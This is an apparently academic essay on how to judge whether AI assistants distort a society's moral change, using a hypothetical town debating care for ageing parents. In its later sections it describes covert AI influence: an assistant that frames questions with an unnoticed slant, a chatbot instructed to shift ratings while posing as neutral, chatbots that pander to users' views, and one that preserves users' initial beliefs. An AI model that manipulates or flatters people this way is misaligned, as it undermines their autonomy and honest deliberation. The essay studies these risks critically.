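Kellogg (2022) lists Kitcher's eleven principles in a review of the book. Their main steps would apply to the town as follows. A daughter who gave up her job to nurse her mother resents that her neighbours expect this of her. Her resentment is enough to raise the matter. People with different views then decide whether it is urgent. If it is, everyone affected looks for a solution, perhaps having the town pay for carers so that parents can stay at home. The solution is justified if people would endorse it in an ideal conversation.

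Kitcher counts a justified solution as progress only if "it would be retained in an indefinitely proceeding sequence of justified resolutions". His test is counterfactual too. To apply it, we would have to know what people would decide in better conversations than any they have had, and whether later people would always keep that decision. Nobody could complete this sequence even in principle, whereas the no-AI path is at least a course of events that might have happened.

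Real towns can hold only a few such reviews, under poor conditions. Suppose a real review lets a bad change stand 70% of the time, where "bad" means only that the ideal series would eventually drop it. A bad change would survive five independent reviews about 17% of the time (0.7⁵), so surviving them would be fair evidence of progress. But if the same assistant briefs every review and makes the same mistake each time, five reviews provide little more evidence than one.

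Another difficulty is that many reforms did not come from conversation. Kellogg quotes a documentary on women's suffrage in the United States: "They didn't give us the vote. We took it." One of Kitcher's commentators argues that much moral progress came about because the oppressed eventually seized some power. Kitcher replies that excluding women was a mistake, and that a better conversation would have brought progress sooner. Kellogg finds both accounts incomplete, because conflict also changes people's habits. For instance, when women went out to work in large numbers during the First World War, it became harder to argue that they were too delicate to vote.

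Kitcher can still count women's suffrage as progress, because people would have endorsed it in an ideal conversation even if they never held one. But suffrage is then progress because of a hypothetical procedure rather than the one that produced it. We can therefore no longer tell whether a change was progress by checking how it came about, which was much of the appeal of proceduralism.

It is also unclear who belongs in the conversation. Lalumera (2025), in *The Experts, the Virtuous and the Wounded*, points to a tension between including everybody and requiring participants to be virtuous. A son who despises his father's carers should take part because the decision affects him, but he lacks the sympathy for them that virtue requires, so the conversation can't meet both conditions.

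### Jaeggi's learning process

Jaeggi's *Progress and Regression*, published in English in 2025, defines progress by how a society changes rather than by rules for discussion. It describes progress as a self-enriching process of learning from experience. A hiker makes progress toward a known summit, but the people who built the first punch-card machines weren't aiming at laptops. They solved an immediate problem, and the solution led to new ones. Jaeggi thinks social progress works the same way, so we can recognize it without first knowing what is good, and we learn what is good by understanding progress.

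Progress takes more than solving problems, however. When a drought causes a famine, the lack of food is what she calls a first-order problem. If droughts are common and the society still hasn't built grain stores, it has a second-order problem, because something about its institutions or beliefs keeps it from responding sensibly. A society progresses when it overcomes second-order problems and so learns how to learn. It regresses when it blocks such learning or loses the ability to do it.

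On Jaeggi's account, a town regresses if it seriously loses its ability to notice and solve its own problems, however well its frail parents are looked after. This could happen if the AI assistant found a good carer for every frail parent, and residents therefore stopped comparing experiences and the council closed its care committee. The figures on daily help would improve, but the town might become worse at handling its own problems. The council could check by trying to deal with a new difficulty without the assistant.

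Her account leaves open what counts as a problem and who decides. She writes that societies solve problems rather than have goals. Wagner (2025), in *Processual Progress, the Deflation of History, and the De-substantiation of Problems*, is not entirely convinced by either half of that claim. A town with too few carers might describe its problem as selfish children, low wages or old people who live too far apart. Each description favours a different solution, so an AI assistant that suggests one description has already influenced what the town will learn.

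### A murderous conference and a banned drug

Sauer, who defends the substantive view, argues that learning to solve problems better is neither sufficient nor necessary for moral progress. To show that it is not sufficient, he cites the Wannsee conference of January 1942, where senior Nazi officials coordinated the murder of Europe's Jews. The officials were drawing on experience to solve what they regarded as a problem.

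Kitcher can easily answer that the victims had no say and the officials had no sympathy for them. Jaeggi can answer that becoming more efficient is not the sort of learning she means. She says that without that distinction, regressive problem-solving could look adequate. In her terms, the Nazi state had closed itself off from experience, including what its victims could have told it. But in both replies, the victims' exclusion matters because they ought to have counted. Unless the procedure itself can show why, the replies depend on a moral standard from outside it.

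Sauer cites the ban on thalidomide and the legal recognition of gay marriage as evidence against necessity. Thalidomide was a sedative that many pregnant women took around 1960, and it left thousands of babies with severe deformities. Sauer says banning it made things better without removing any earlier block on people's ability to solve problems. Gay marriage extended an existing solution to people who had been excluded for no good reason.

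Jaeggi could reply that both cases involved more learning than Sauer allows. After thalidomide, governments demanded much stricter tests of new drugs, a good example of solving a second-order problem. Gay marriage followed decades of argument about what marriage is for. But this reply doesn't fully answer the objection. Even if governments had banned thalidomide and learned nothing else, fewer babies would have been born with deformities.

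Jaeggi would probably call such a change an improvement but not progress. She compares it to waking up one morning able to fly. It would be strange to say you had made progress in flying overnight, because you hadn't learned anything. That seems right about the word "progress", and her usage resembles the narrow sense of moral progress. But you would still be able to fly, so Sauer's objection succeeds on the evaluation question.

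Sauer also accuses Jaeggi of "cryptonormativism", Jürgen Habermas's term for Michel Foucault's habit of relying on moral values without admitting it. Sauer says Jaeggi treats women's emancipation as progress because women became freer and more equal, which is a judgement about the result. Jaeggi denies that description and evaluation can be separated. For her, "progress" is like "cruelty", a word that describes and judges at once. But if someone claimed to have learned from experience that women's freedom was a loss, she would still have to explain why freedom matters in order to answer them.

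### When nobody complains

Kitcher's procedure starts with a complaint, but the people with most to complain about may accept their situation. He calls this *false consciousness*. It occurs when a community holds that certain ways of life suit some people and not others, and at least some of those it excludes agree, although they could have lived that way successfully. In the extreme case, everybody agrees. If every woman in a town accepts that daughters should give up their careers to nurse their parents, even sympathetic men may conclude that the arrangement is fine.

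This is close to the problem of adaptive preferences, but it prevents the procedure from starting as well as making approval unreliable. Kitcher therefore adds that societies should regularly review such restrictions even when nobody objects to them.

Lane doubts that a pure proceduralist can justify this duty:

1. If only the procedure determines what is morally wrong, nothing is wrong until the procedure identifies it.
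2. The procedure responds to complaints.
3. In the extreme case, nobody complains.
4. So in the extreme case there is nothing wrong, and no reason for a review.

A belief with a bad history may survive a good conversation, and some of the women might have come to accept their situation in complete freedom, so the fact that men silenced their grandmothers may not be enough to discount their acceptance. Lane concludes that a pure proceduralist must either give up the duty or judge the women's situation by an outside standard. He would give up the duty, because people almost always need somebody else to tell them that something is wrong.

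That is a lot to give up, because the women without clean water in Martha Nussbaum's example had a problem before anybody told them so. A pure proceduralist might instead include regular reviews in the procedure, arguing that these have often brought out complaints that people later thought justified. This seems a better reply than Lane allows. But a review that tells people about other ways of living may create their discontent instead of revealing it, and we cannot tell which it did without an outside standard.

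An AI assistant could cause this difficulty in practice. Suppose 30 daughters a year used to complain to the council about the burden of caring for their parents. The assistant now consoles them so well that only two complain, although they spend as many hours on care as before. The council follows Kitcher's first steps faithfully and finds almost nothing to discuss. With the daughters' permission, the assistant could instead have told the council that hundreds of daughters had privately described the same exhaustion, each thinking she was the only one.

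Lane's deeper objection is that a pure proceduralist has to explain why progress matters morally at all. If people invented ethics to avoid the unpleasantness of living with selfish neighbours, the procedure serves their interests. But people who opposed slavery thought it was wrong, not merely that it made life unpleasant. Lane still considers the question open. He suggests that moral facts might be real in a similar way to money and marriage, which are real because people take part in them together.

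### Who gets a seat

Blunden and Lane (2024), in *Vindicating universalism*, identify the unstated norm in Kitcher's procedure as moral universalism, the view that all human beings have equal moral standing because they are human, whatever their relationship to us. Kitcher's first and third conditions depend on this norm. If only members of one's own tribe mattered, there would be no reason to hear everyone affected or to treat them as equals.

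This makes the method circular as a defence of some of the clearest cases of progress, such as when people started treating strangers and slaves as equals. That change passes Kitcher's test only because he has already given strangers and slaves an equal place in the discussion. A planter in 1780 would have objected to giving slaves an equal place before the discussion even began. Blunden and Lane note that support for universalism still varies widely between countries.

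Blunden and Lane try to solve this problem by explaining what universalism is good for. Norms that apply to everyone help large numbers of strangers cooperate, and help most when people believe in them for their own sake rather than for the benefits. Blunden and Lane say this explanation vindicates universalism without morally justifying it. It gives people who already accept the norm more confidence in it, but it wouldn't persuade a planter who cooperated profitably with other planters.

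Stating the norm openly would be more honest. Kitcher's method would then combine one substantive principle, that everybody counts equally, with a good way of finding out what follows from it. This is probably a stronger position than pure proceduralism, because if a conversation ends in cruelty to people too weak to resist, we can say that it went wrong without having to find a broken rule.

### An AI in the conversation

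In Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*, the philosopher Julia Hermann reports that Kitcher thinks technology can help people hold these conversations. Hermann wonders whether people can sympathize with each other online as they do in person. Besides connecting people, an AI system could advise them, moderate the discussion or draft the text they vote on.

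*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiments on drafting. They tested the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher who based norms on free discussion among everyone affected. Small groups of people in Britain considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person wrote down an opinion, and a language model drafted statements for the whole group. Another model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system used these predictions to select the most promising ones. The members then ranked those drafts and criticized the winner, and the system revised it.

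In all, 5,734 people took part. In one comparison, people preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time over one written by a group member acting as mediator. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. Results were similar in an online citizens' assembly of about 200 people, chosen to resemble the British population. Successful statements kept to the majority's position but also included points from dissenters.

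The 56% preference is a modest lead, and the human mediators were not professionals. The rise in agreement isn't by itself evidence of moral progress, because people can agree on something false or cruel, and the machine didn't check facts. For Kitcher, agreement matters only if his three conditions hold, so we need to know how an AI affects each of them.

AI can help most with taking part. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) consider how AI might ease the difficulty of combining mass participation, serious discussion and political equality. In the town, a housebound mother could dictate her opinion at midnight, and the AI could pass her point on to thousands of neighbours.

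But an AI can also leave people out of a conversation they appear to have joined. DeliberationBank (2025) collected 3,000 people's opinions and tested how well language models summarized them. The models tended to under-represent minority positions. If the assembly reads only such a summary, it could miss those positions even though the attendance record shows that everybody took part. Other people may stay away because of the AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 Germans and found them less willing to join a discussion run by AI than the same discussion run by people.

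Some of those affected can't take part in the conversation. Kitcher wants conversations about global warming to include the perspectives of future generations. An AI might speak for them, or for someone with advanced dementia, but they can't correct it if it misrepresents them, and its developers will have influenced what it says on their behalf.

**Being informed.** An AI adviser can answer a resident's questions about the cost of care homes in language she understands. But it may give everyone the same wrong answer. At an ordinary meeting, somebody who has just paid the bill may correct somebody who underestimates the cost. Outsiders can at least check this condition fairly easily by comparing the adviser's answers with independent records.

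**Sympathy** is the condition that an AI can break least noticeably. Suppose a daughter writes that on some days she hates her mother and wants to walk out, and an AI moderator rewrites this as a wish for more support for carers. Her neighbours find the new version reasonable and answer kindly, so the discussion looks more sympathetic, but they never learn how desperate she is. In Kitcher's method, resentment is a sign of a problem, so removing it from the text may also remove the problem from the agenda. A simple precaution is to let everyone read the original messages and to ask the daughter whether the summary is fair.

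An AI could also meet all three conditions and still decide the outcome by choosing which statement to draft. Suppose 80 of 100 residents would accept a statement that parents should live with their children where possible, and 80 would accept one that families should choose whatever suits them. Then at least 60 would accept either one. The town will probably adopt whichever statement the AI proposes, by a large majority, and many parents will live differently depending on which one it is.

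On the imperfect view, the town can compare what happens to parents and carers under each statement, and change course if it chose badly. A pure proceduralist who thought the procedure was sound would have to call either result progress, even if the AI favoured one for no good reason. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will*, warn against using such tools to make binding decisions. It would also help if residents and several independently built systems wrote competing drafts and the residents voted on all of them.

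## Preserving moral diversity

The fourth proposed substitute for recorded history is to require an AI system to leave enough variety in people's moral views for them to find and correct their mistakes. We could require this even though we may not know how a society's morals should change. An assistant would fail this test if nearly everyone in the town came to think alike about what children owe their parents, whichever view they settled on.

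Preserving moral diversity is meant to prevent lock-in, in which one set of beliefs or values is dominant and very hard to revise. To check whether diversity is preserved, evaluators seem to need only a count of the views in the town. They can make that count without deciding who is right about the old duty, and apparently without estimating what the town would have been like without the assistant.

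### Experiments in living

John Stuart Mill made the classic case for moral variety in *On Liberty* (1859). He wanted people to be free to try different ways of life ("experiments of living") as long as they didn't injure others, because he thought we learn what a way of life is worth when somebody tries it. In the town, one family might keep a grandmother at home, another might choose a care home, and three widows might share a house and a nurse. If the assistant steers everybody towards care homes, nobody will learn how well the other arrangements would have worked.

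Mill valued variety partly for its own sake. He thought that choosing how to live was part of happiness, and that people develop their judgement only by using it. On this view, a daughter who does whatever the assistant recommends loses something even if its advice is excellent.

Variety also protects against error. The common view may be false or, as Mill thought happened more often, each side may hold part of the truth. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) gives a sense of how much variety can help, using a simulation of 60 people judging whether online information is credible. Their own judgement is right 70% of the time, and an AI's is right 85% of the time. The group reaches the right answer in 85% of runs when everyone sees the same AI's verdict, and in 99% when each person has a separate AI that is equally accurate but makes independent mistakes. The gain would be smaller with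 real assistants, whose mistakes are unlikely to be independent.

Finally, a loss of variety in moral views can be a warning sign. If every pupil in a class makes the same odd spelling mistake, the teacher suspects copying. But pupils also agree when they have all learned the right spelling, so a loss of variety is only a reason to investigate.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, offer a mathematical account of how an AI and its users could lock themselves into a false belief without anyone lying or manipulating. It works as follows:

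1. There is a true value, μ, that everyone is trying to estimate. It might be how much the average frail parent suffers in a care home. At each step, everyone makes a new observation of μ, with some random error.
2. Each person's private estimate is the average of her own observations. Her confidence in it, p, rises by the same amount with each new one.
3. She also hears what others believe, and combines their beliefs with her private estimate, giving more weight to the more confident ones.
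4. A table of numbers called the trust matrix, W, sets how far she discounts other people's confidence. An entry of 0 means that she ignores somebody, 0.1 that she counts a tenth of his confidence, and 1 that she trusts him as much as herself.
5. Nobody can see where anyone else's belief came from. If a daughter tells the AI her opinion and it works that opinion into its next answer, she takes the answer as independent evidence and counts her own opinion twice. The AI then learns from her strengthened belief.

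Total confidence, q, therefore has two sources:

qₜ₊₁ = pₜ₊₁ + W qₜ

The first term is confidence from people's own observations, which grows steadily. The second is confidence that comes back to them from others, some of which they may have already counted.

Suppose one AI talks with N − 1 people who don't talk to each other. The AI trusts each person to degree λ₁, and each person trusts the AI to degree λ₂. Confidence is multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ each time it passes from the AI to the people and back. If this product is 1 or less, everyone's belief approaches the truth as observations accumulate. If it is more than 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially and outweighs new observations, and everyone becomes certain of the wrong value.

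With 100 people, N is 101, and a small difference in trust is enough to cross the threshold:

| Trust in each direction | (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ | Recycled confidence after ten round trips | Where beliefs end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.12 times the original | the truth |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | unchanged | the truth, but with too much confidence |
| 0.11 | 1.21 | 6.7 times the original | a false value |

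A trust of 0.11 sounds modest, since it means ignoring almost nine tenths of what the other side claims to know. With 10,000 people, anything above 0.01 would be enough for lock-in. But Qiu and colleagues warn against applying the formula to larger and larger groups, because people tend to give each member of a large group less weight. For example, a talk with five friends may sway somebody more than a poll of five million people. If the AI divided its trust equally among its users, so that λ₁ was 1/(N − 1), the product would be λ₂, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than they trust themselves.

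The false value can also be close to the truth. In this example the early errors of 100 people largely cancel out, and the equations imply that at a trust of 0.11 the final belief typically misses μ by only about 3% of the standard error of a single observation. The more serious problem is that the belief can't change afterwards. If care homes became much worse after beliefs had settled, the residents would see this, but their new observations would carry almost no weight against the recycled confidence.

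All this assumes that there is a true value to find, which is reasonable for the harm care homes do but less obviously so for what a daughter owes her mother. If moral questions have right answers and experience is evidence about them, the model applies to them too. If they have no right answers, people can't converge on a false belief, but they still become far more confident than their own reasons justify. Someone who thinks there are no moral truths can also object that where people end up depends on accidents. Two towns with the same wages and care homes could become certain of opposite duties because of what a few people happened to tell the assistant in its first month.

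### A hundred simulated people and a year of real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play 100 people with opinions on four topics from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model played an authority that the people believed to be an expert, although it got its opinions from theirs. In each round, everyone consulted the authority and updated their view, and another model placed the views on a scale from 0 to 1. The group converged near 0.1 or 0.9 on all four topics. One topic was whether people will remember the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg as a failure for not retiring earlier. Views on it started in two camps, with an average near 0.5, and ended around 0.9.

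The instructions probably contributed to this result. They required the simulated people to take an "unambiguous stance" in fewer than ten words, which discourages mixed opinions, and required the authority to choose one of the existing beliefs. The simulation never introduced new evidence, so it shows that opinions can converge but not that they would be hard to change afterwards. Qiu and colleagues propose testing this next.

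Their real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through another website over a year. They used language models to extract more than five million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. They then measured how widely users' concepts were spread over the tree:

D = 1 − log E[|T| / |T_uv|] / log |T|

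Here |T| is the number of concepts in the tree, u and v are two concepts picked at random from users' messages, and |T_uv| is the number of concepts on the smallest branch that contains both. D is 1 if the concepts in the messages have nothing to do with each other and 0 if they are all the same. In a tree of a million concepts, D is 0.5 if the smallest branch containing a typical pair has a thousand.

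The main analysis used only the 2.5% of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion. Qiu and colleagues checked whether diversity fell over the year, and whether its trend bent downwards when the website switched to a newer version of the model. Most other causes change gradually, so a sudden bend on that date suggests the new version helped cause it.

| | Conversations with GPT-4 | Conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo |
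|---|---|---|
| Value-laden concepts over the year | diversity fell | diversity rose |
| All concepts over the year | diversity fell | diversity fell |
| Trend in value-laden concepts at a version switch | bent downwards at the one switch tested | bent downwards at both switches tested |

The rise with GPT-3.5-turbo fits the hypothesis poorly. People may have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, but Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains such a large difference in value-laden concepts. They suggest that users may also learn to explore more with an AI as they discover what it can do. The changes in trend at the version switches are more consistent, though one of the alternative measures rose slightly at one switch. When they followed the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to less diversity after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant,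 and neither was for the main measure.

Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. The measure also records what people talk about, not what they think. A resident might have used to ask for arguments for the old duty but now ask for arguments against it. She has changed her mind, but her concepts are the same. If everyone in the town did this, they would all agree morally, but D might not change.

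### Whether AI is making people more alike

Other studies look more directly at moral judgement. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared language models with people on 1,618 real dilemmas from an online advice forum. The models' judgements matched people's well when people agreed, and much less well when they disagreed, which is when somebody is most likely to want advice. *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models a standard questionnaire about moral concerns for 19 cultural contexts, and found that the models' answers made the cultures look more alike than people's own answers do. Larger models weren't consistently better.

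*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews how such a bias might spread. A model learns to predict likely words, which favours common phrases and ideas. People adopt some of these, and later models learn from what those people write. The paper adds that the resulting middle ground isn't neutral, because English-speaking and wealthier people wrote a disproportionate share of the training text.

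Other experiments support Jakesch and colleagues' finding that a slanted writing assistant can draw its users towards one position. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people. When an assistant offered slanted suggestions as people wrote, the attitudes they expressed afterwards moved towards its position. The topics included the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. *Reactive Writers* (2026) analysed 1,291 writing sessions about social media and found that people who wrote with an AI covered a narrower range of topics than those who wrote alone. But in both studies, as in most of the persuasion trials, the researchers gave the AI its slant.

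*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary assistants make people seem more alike. In the study, 1,501 British adults wrote short paragraphs on political questions. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then produced another version from the writer's paragraph, notes or rating, which the writer could edit. Writers edited only 23% of these versions and preferred them to their own paragraphs in 63% of cases. More than 10,000 readers then rated the paragraphs without knowing which were AI-assisted. The AI-assisted paragraphs were rated more alike on 22 of 29 attributes. They also made the writers seem more confident, less angry and more extreme in their opinions.

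The study measured how readers saw the writers, so the writers themselves may not have changed their minds. But residents who know each other's opinions mostly from AI-assisted letters and posts could still misjudge how much their neighbours disagree, and how angry some of them are. Warning writers about the distortions didn't make them edit more.

Using several assistants might help preserve moral diversity. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) cites work by Sachdeva and van Nuenen, who found that models often disagree about everyday moral dilemmas. But the three models that Röttger and colleagues tested never had significant effects in opposite directions, so the town may get more variety in moral verdicts than in how people come across.

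Including people may also help preserve diversity. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which networks of AIs lost diversity as they revised stories, while networks that mixed AIs with people kept a better balance between diversity and creativity.

*AI Pandering*, however, tested chatbots in conversations about immigration, elections and vaccines with simulated users of various political outlooks. In 60–90% of conversations the chatbots moved towards the user's initial view, and they recommended different news sources to users with different politics. An assistant like this could preserve the full range of views in a town while making each resident more certain of her existing view and unlikely to change it. Counting the town's different views would not reveal this.

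### When agreement is progress

The simplest way to measure moral variety is to ask how often two people picked at random would disagree. If a share p of the population hold a view and the rest reject it, the chance is

2p(1 − p)

This measure of diversity is highest, at 50%, when the population is evenly split, and zero when everyone agrees. A country that starts out evenly split over slavery and ends up unanimously against it has lost all its diversity on the question. If less diversity were always worse, abolition would count as moral decline.

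Mill anticipated this objection. He thought that as people improve, they dispute fewer and fewer questions, and he called this narrowing of opinion "inevitable and indispensable". He thought it was good when the winning opinion is true and dangerous when it is false. That seems right, but it means we can't tell whether a fall in diversity is good without judging the winning view by a substantive standard. The fourth substitute was supposed to let evaluators avoid that judgement.

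Convergence can also come from fair discussion. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) examined how people's opinions changed when they deliberated together. The variance of opinions fell on 40 of 44 questions, and by more than a tenth on 20 of them. An evaluator who treated every loss of diversity as a sign of manipulation would have judged these discussions manipulative.

Mill did see a drawback in agreement, even on the truth, because people who never hear an objection forget why they hold their view. He wanted teachers to find a substitute for the missing opponents that would confront a pupil with the difficulties of a question as forcefully as "a dissentient champion, eager for his conversion". An AI could play this part, even for a view that nobody in the town still holds.

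*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) describes a small experiment of roughly this kind, with 83 participants. Among those whose chatbot always disagreed with them, 59% changed their opinion, compared with 31% of those whose chatbot was balanced. An opponent evidently makes people reconsider, but the result doesn't show that they reconsidered well. Mill wanted pupils to understand their opinions better, whether or not they changed them.

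### Diversity of what, and among whom

Variety can disappear in one respect and survive in another. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), an analysis of more than 880,000 texts found that language models make people's writing styles more alike without changing the overall meaning. This makes writers harder to recognize by their style, but it doesn't make their moral views less varied. Opinions can also change without behaviour changing. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people discussed a decision that affected others, with real incentives, and neither AI nor human advice changed what they did. The town's experiments in living might therefore continue for some time after its opinions had converged.

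It also matters who disagrees with whom. Suppose half the people in each of two equal-sized towns accept the old duty. In another such pair, everyone in one town accepts it and everyone in the other rejects it. Overall support is 50% in both cases. In the first pair, people hear the other side from their neighbours. In the second they rarely do, but anyone can compare how parents fare in the two towns. Mill's argument calls for both kinds of variety, and you can't tell them apart from a single figure for the whole population.

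More variety isn't always better, either. Sourati (2026), the published version of the review on homogenization, grants that too much diversity can make it harder to communicate and coordinate. A more serious objection is that some of the preserved variety may be cruel, such as a father hitting his son.

Mill's answer is that experiments are protected only when they don't injure others. He also gave opinions more freedom than actions. He would let people print that corn dealers starve the poor, but not shout it to an angry mob outside a dealer's house. Likewise, the town can let people defend corporal punishment in print and still forbid it. But somebody has to decide who counts as "others". A planter in 1780 might have claimed that how he treated his slaves was his own affair. Answering him requires the principle behind Kitcher's procedure, that everybody counts equally, so Mill's standard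 isn't neutral between moral views either.

The baseline is also a problem. When support for the old duty fell from 70% to 40%, the chance that two residents would disagree about it rose from 42% to 48%, so by this measure the town became more diverse. Whether the assistant preserved diversity depends on what would have happened without it. If support would have fallen to 20%, the chance of disagreement would have been 32%, and the assistant preserved diversity. If support would have fallen to 55%, the chance would have been 49.5%, and the assistant made almost no difference.

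The deliberation study illustrates the same point. Opinions also moved closer together on nearly every question in its control group, which didn't deliberate. Without that group, readers might have credited deliberation with the whole change.

### Whether people can still change their minds

Defenders of the diversity standard can reply that it only needs to preserve people's capacity to dissent and to revise what they think. Then unanimous opposition to slavery is no cause for concern if people could still hear and answer an argument for the other side. A town with many opinions would fail the standard if nobody in it could change their mind in response to new evidence. This standard is better than counting views and addresses the worry about lock-in more directly, but it is harder to measure.

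One approach is to supply new evidence and observe the response. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) gave AI models repeated reports that contained nothing new over three rounds, then gave each model one piece of fresh evidence. Models that had learned to discount second-hand reports drifted less during the repetition and responded more accurately to the fresh evidence. This suggests that developers can reduce double counting on the AI's side. The simulated people only repeated what they had heard, so the study doesn't show whether real people would do the same.

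Evaluators could adapt the test for the town. Suppose inspectors find that local care homes have become less safe. Before the news spreads, evaluators could ask 100 randomly chosen residents about the duty before and after showing them the findings, then ask a similar group who hadn't seen the findings. They could start before the assistant arrives and repeat the exercise every few years with new findings of similar importance.

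The average change in belief would not be enough. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people received feedback while working with an AI, and found that their stated beliefs often didn't move at all. It recommends asking first whether a belief moves, and only then how far. In the town, 50 of the 100 residents might move by 10 points each before the assistant arrives. Ten years later, only 20 might move, but by 25 points each. The average is 5 points both times, but the number of people who respond to the evidence has fallen by more than half. Some residents whose answers don't move may be rounding them on the survey scale, so evaluators should also ask them for their reasons.

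Changing one's view more isn't always better, since somebody who abandons her view whenever a chatbot disagrees with her is easily led rather than open-minded. Evaluators could test for this by giving another group a report with an obvious flaw. People who are good at revising their views should change them much more in response to the sound report than to the flawed one. This test works for facts about care homes. For purely moral arguments, evaluators would first have to decide which ones are sound, and people who disagree about the duty may disagree about that too.

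The capacity to dissent needs a separate test, because a resident may be able to change her mind but be afraid to say so. Evaluators could compare what people write in anonymous surveys with what they say at public meetings. They could also ask the assistant to argue for several moral positions, including rare ones, and have people who hold each position judge whether the assistant represented it fairly. If only people in the majority think their view was represented fairly, dissenters are getting worse help than the majority.

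The assistant might still influence these results. It could coach residents to sound open-minded, or keep a few eccentrics talking so that the town appears to have a debate. Evaluators can make this harder by writing the questions themselves, keeping them secret and testing residents without the assistant. They would also have to decide how much capacity is enough, and could set a minimum in advance. They would need to estimate how the town would have developed without AI only if it fell below that minimum, to decide whether the assistant was to blame.

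Even a society that passes may be slow to correct a serious wrong. Britain in 1780 had a lively press and some outspoken opponents of slavery, but Parliament didn't vote to abolish slavery in most of the colonies until 1833, and many of the people enslaved in 1780 had died by then.

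## The four tests applied to the same cases

The four substitutes for recorded history can give different results for the same events. Evaluators can find out where by using all four as tests on the earlier example of a town where support for the duty to house ageing parents falls from 70% to 40% in ten years. The versions below differ only in how that fall happens.

### Four versions of the town

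In the open version, residents argue about the duty at home, in church and in the local paper, and the assistant gives them the best case for each side. People who gave up the duty know how the assistant influenced them and are glad they changed. The 40% who still believe in it say so loudly. Without the assistant, support would have fallen only to 55%, because fewer people would have heard the case against the duty.

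In the framed version, support would also have fallen to 55%. But the assistant treats the question as one about daughters' careers and rarely mentions lonely parents. Everything it tells people is true, nobody notices the slant, and residents are content with their new views.

In the held-back version, support would have fallen to 20%. The assistant learned in its first year what each resident believed and has served those beliefs ever since. If a daughter believed in the duty, it found her a builder to add a bedroom and never mentioned that many of her neighbours were reconsidering it.

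In the uniform version, conversations are as fair as in the open version, but four neighbouring towns also use the assistant. Without it, support would have been 55% in this town and 25%, 40%, 70% and 85% in the others. With it, support is 40% and people give the same reasons in all five towns.

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as passing. Suppose a town passes the path test if support is within 5 points of where it would have been without the assistant, and the endorsement test if most people who changed their minds approve of the change. It passes the legitimacy test if the assistant left people able to direct how their views change and didn't prevent those views from changing. It passes the diversity test if a substantial variety of views survives, both within the town and between towns.

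| Version | Path without AI | Endorsement | Legitimacy | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | fails (15 points below) | passes | passes | passes |
| Framed | fails (15 points below) | passes, at least until residents learn of the slant | fails | passes on a count of views |
| Held-back | fails (20 points above) | passes, but leaves out the people held back | fails | passes on a count of views |
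| Uniform | fails (15 points below) | passes | passes, judged one conversation at a time | fails |

### Why the verdicts differ

Every version fails the path test because the test measures only how far the assistant moved opinion. The open and framed versions both score 15 points, although the assistant argued fairly in only one of them. In the uniform version, the neighbouring town that would have reached 40% anyway passes, even though it can no longer learn from towns that do things differently.

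In the framed version, endorsement and legitimacy conflict because people can approve of a view without knowing how they came to hold it. The chatbot in Teng and colleagues' experiment worked similarly. Its instructions described it as an ethics coach with a "neutral position", but also told it to influence people's ratings subtly without revealing the direction. If a participant said she had changed her mind, the chatbot was to let her summarize her reasons. An evaluator who read only that summary would think she had considered the matter and reached her own conclusion.

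*Who's in Charge?* describes a related case, in which someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. She has the facts right, but an AI she talks to pressures her, without her noticing, into thinking that economic needs should come first. The residents of the framed town may be in her position. If evaluators told them what the assistant had left out and most of them withdrew their approval, the endorsement and legitimacy tests would give the same result. If most still approved, the result would be harder to interpret, because the slant may have changed how they judge what was left out.

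In the held-back version, 20 of every 100 residents believe in the duty only because of the assistant. They haven't changed their minds, so nobody asks them whether they approve of a change. The assistant didn't trick them, so this version fails the legitimacy test only because that test also covers preventing legitimate change.

Carroll and colleagues show how an AI could come to behave like this. Under an objective they call initial reward, developers learn a person's preferences at the start and train the AI to satisfy those preferences from then on. A therapy chatbot trained this way on a man who endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought would keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have questioned them. Relearning his preferences every year might not help, because if the chatbot has kept them from changing, he will state the same ones again.

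The diversity test does worse here, because counting views favours the assistant. Support of 40% leaves the town more varied than 20% would have, but only because the assistant kept people from changing their minds. The assistant might well fail a test of whether residents could still revise their views.

In the uniform version, the result of the diversity test depends on whether evaluators compare individuals or towns. If they pick two people at random from all five towns, the chance that they disagree is 48%, hardly less than the 49.5% expected without the assistant. But the gap between the highest and lowest towns has shrunk from 60 points to zero.

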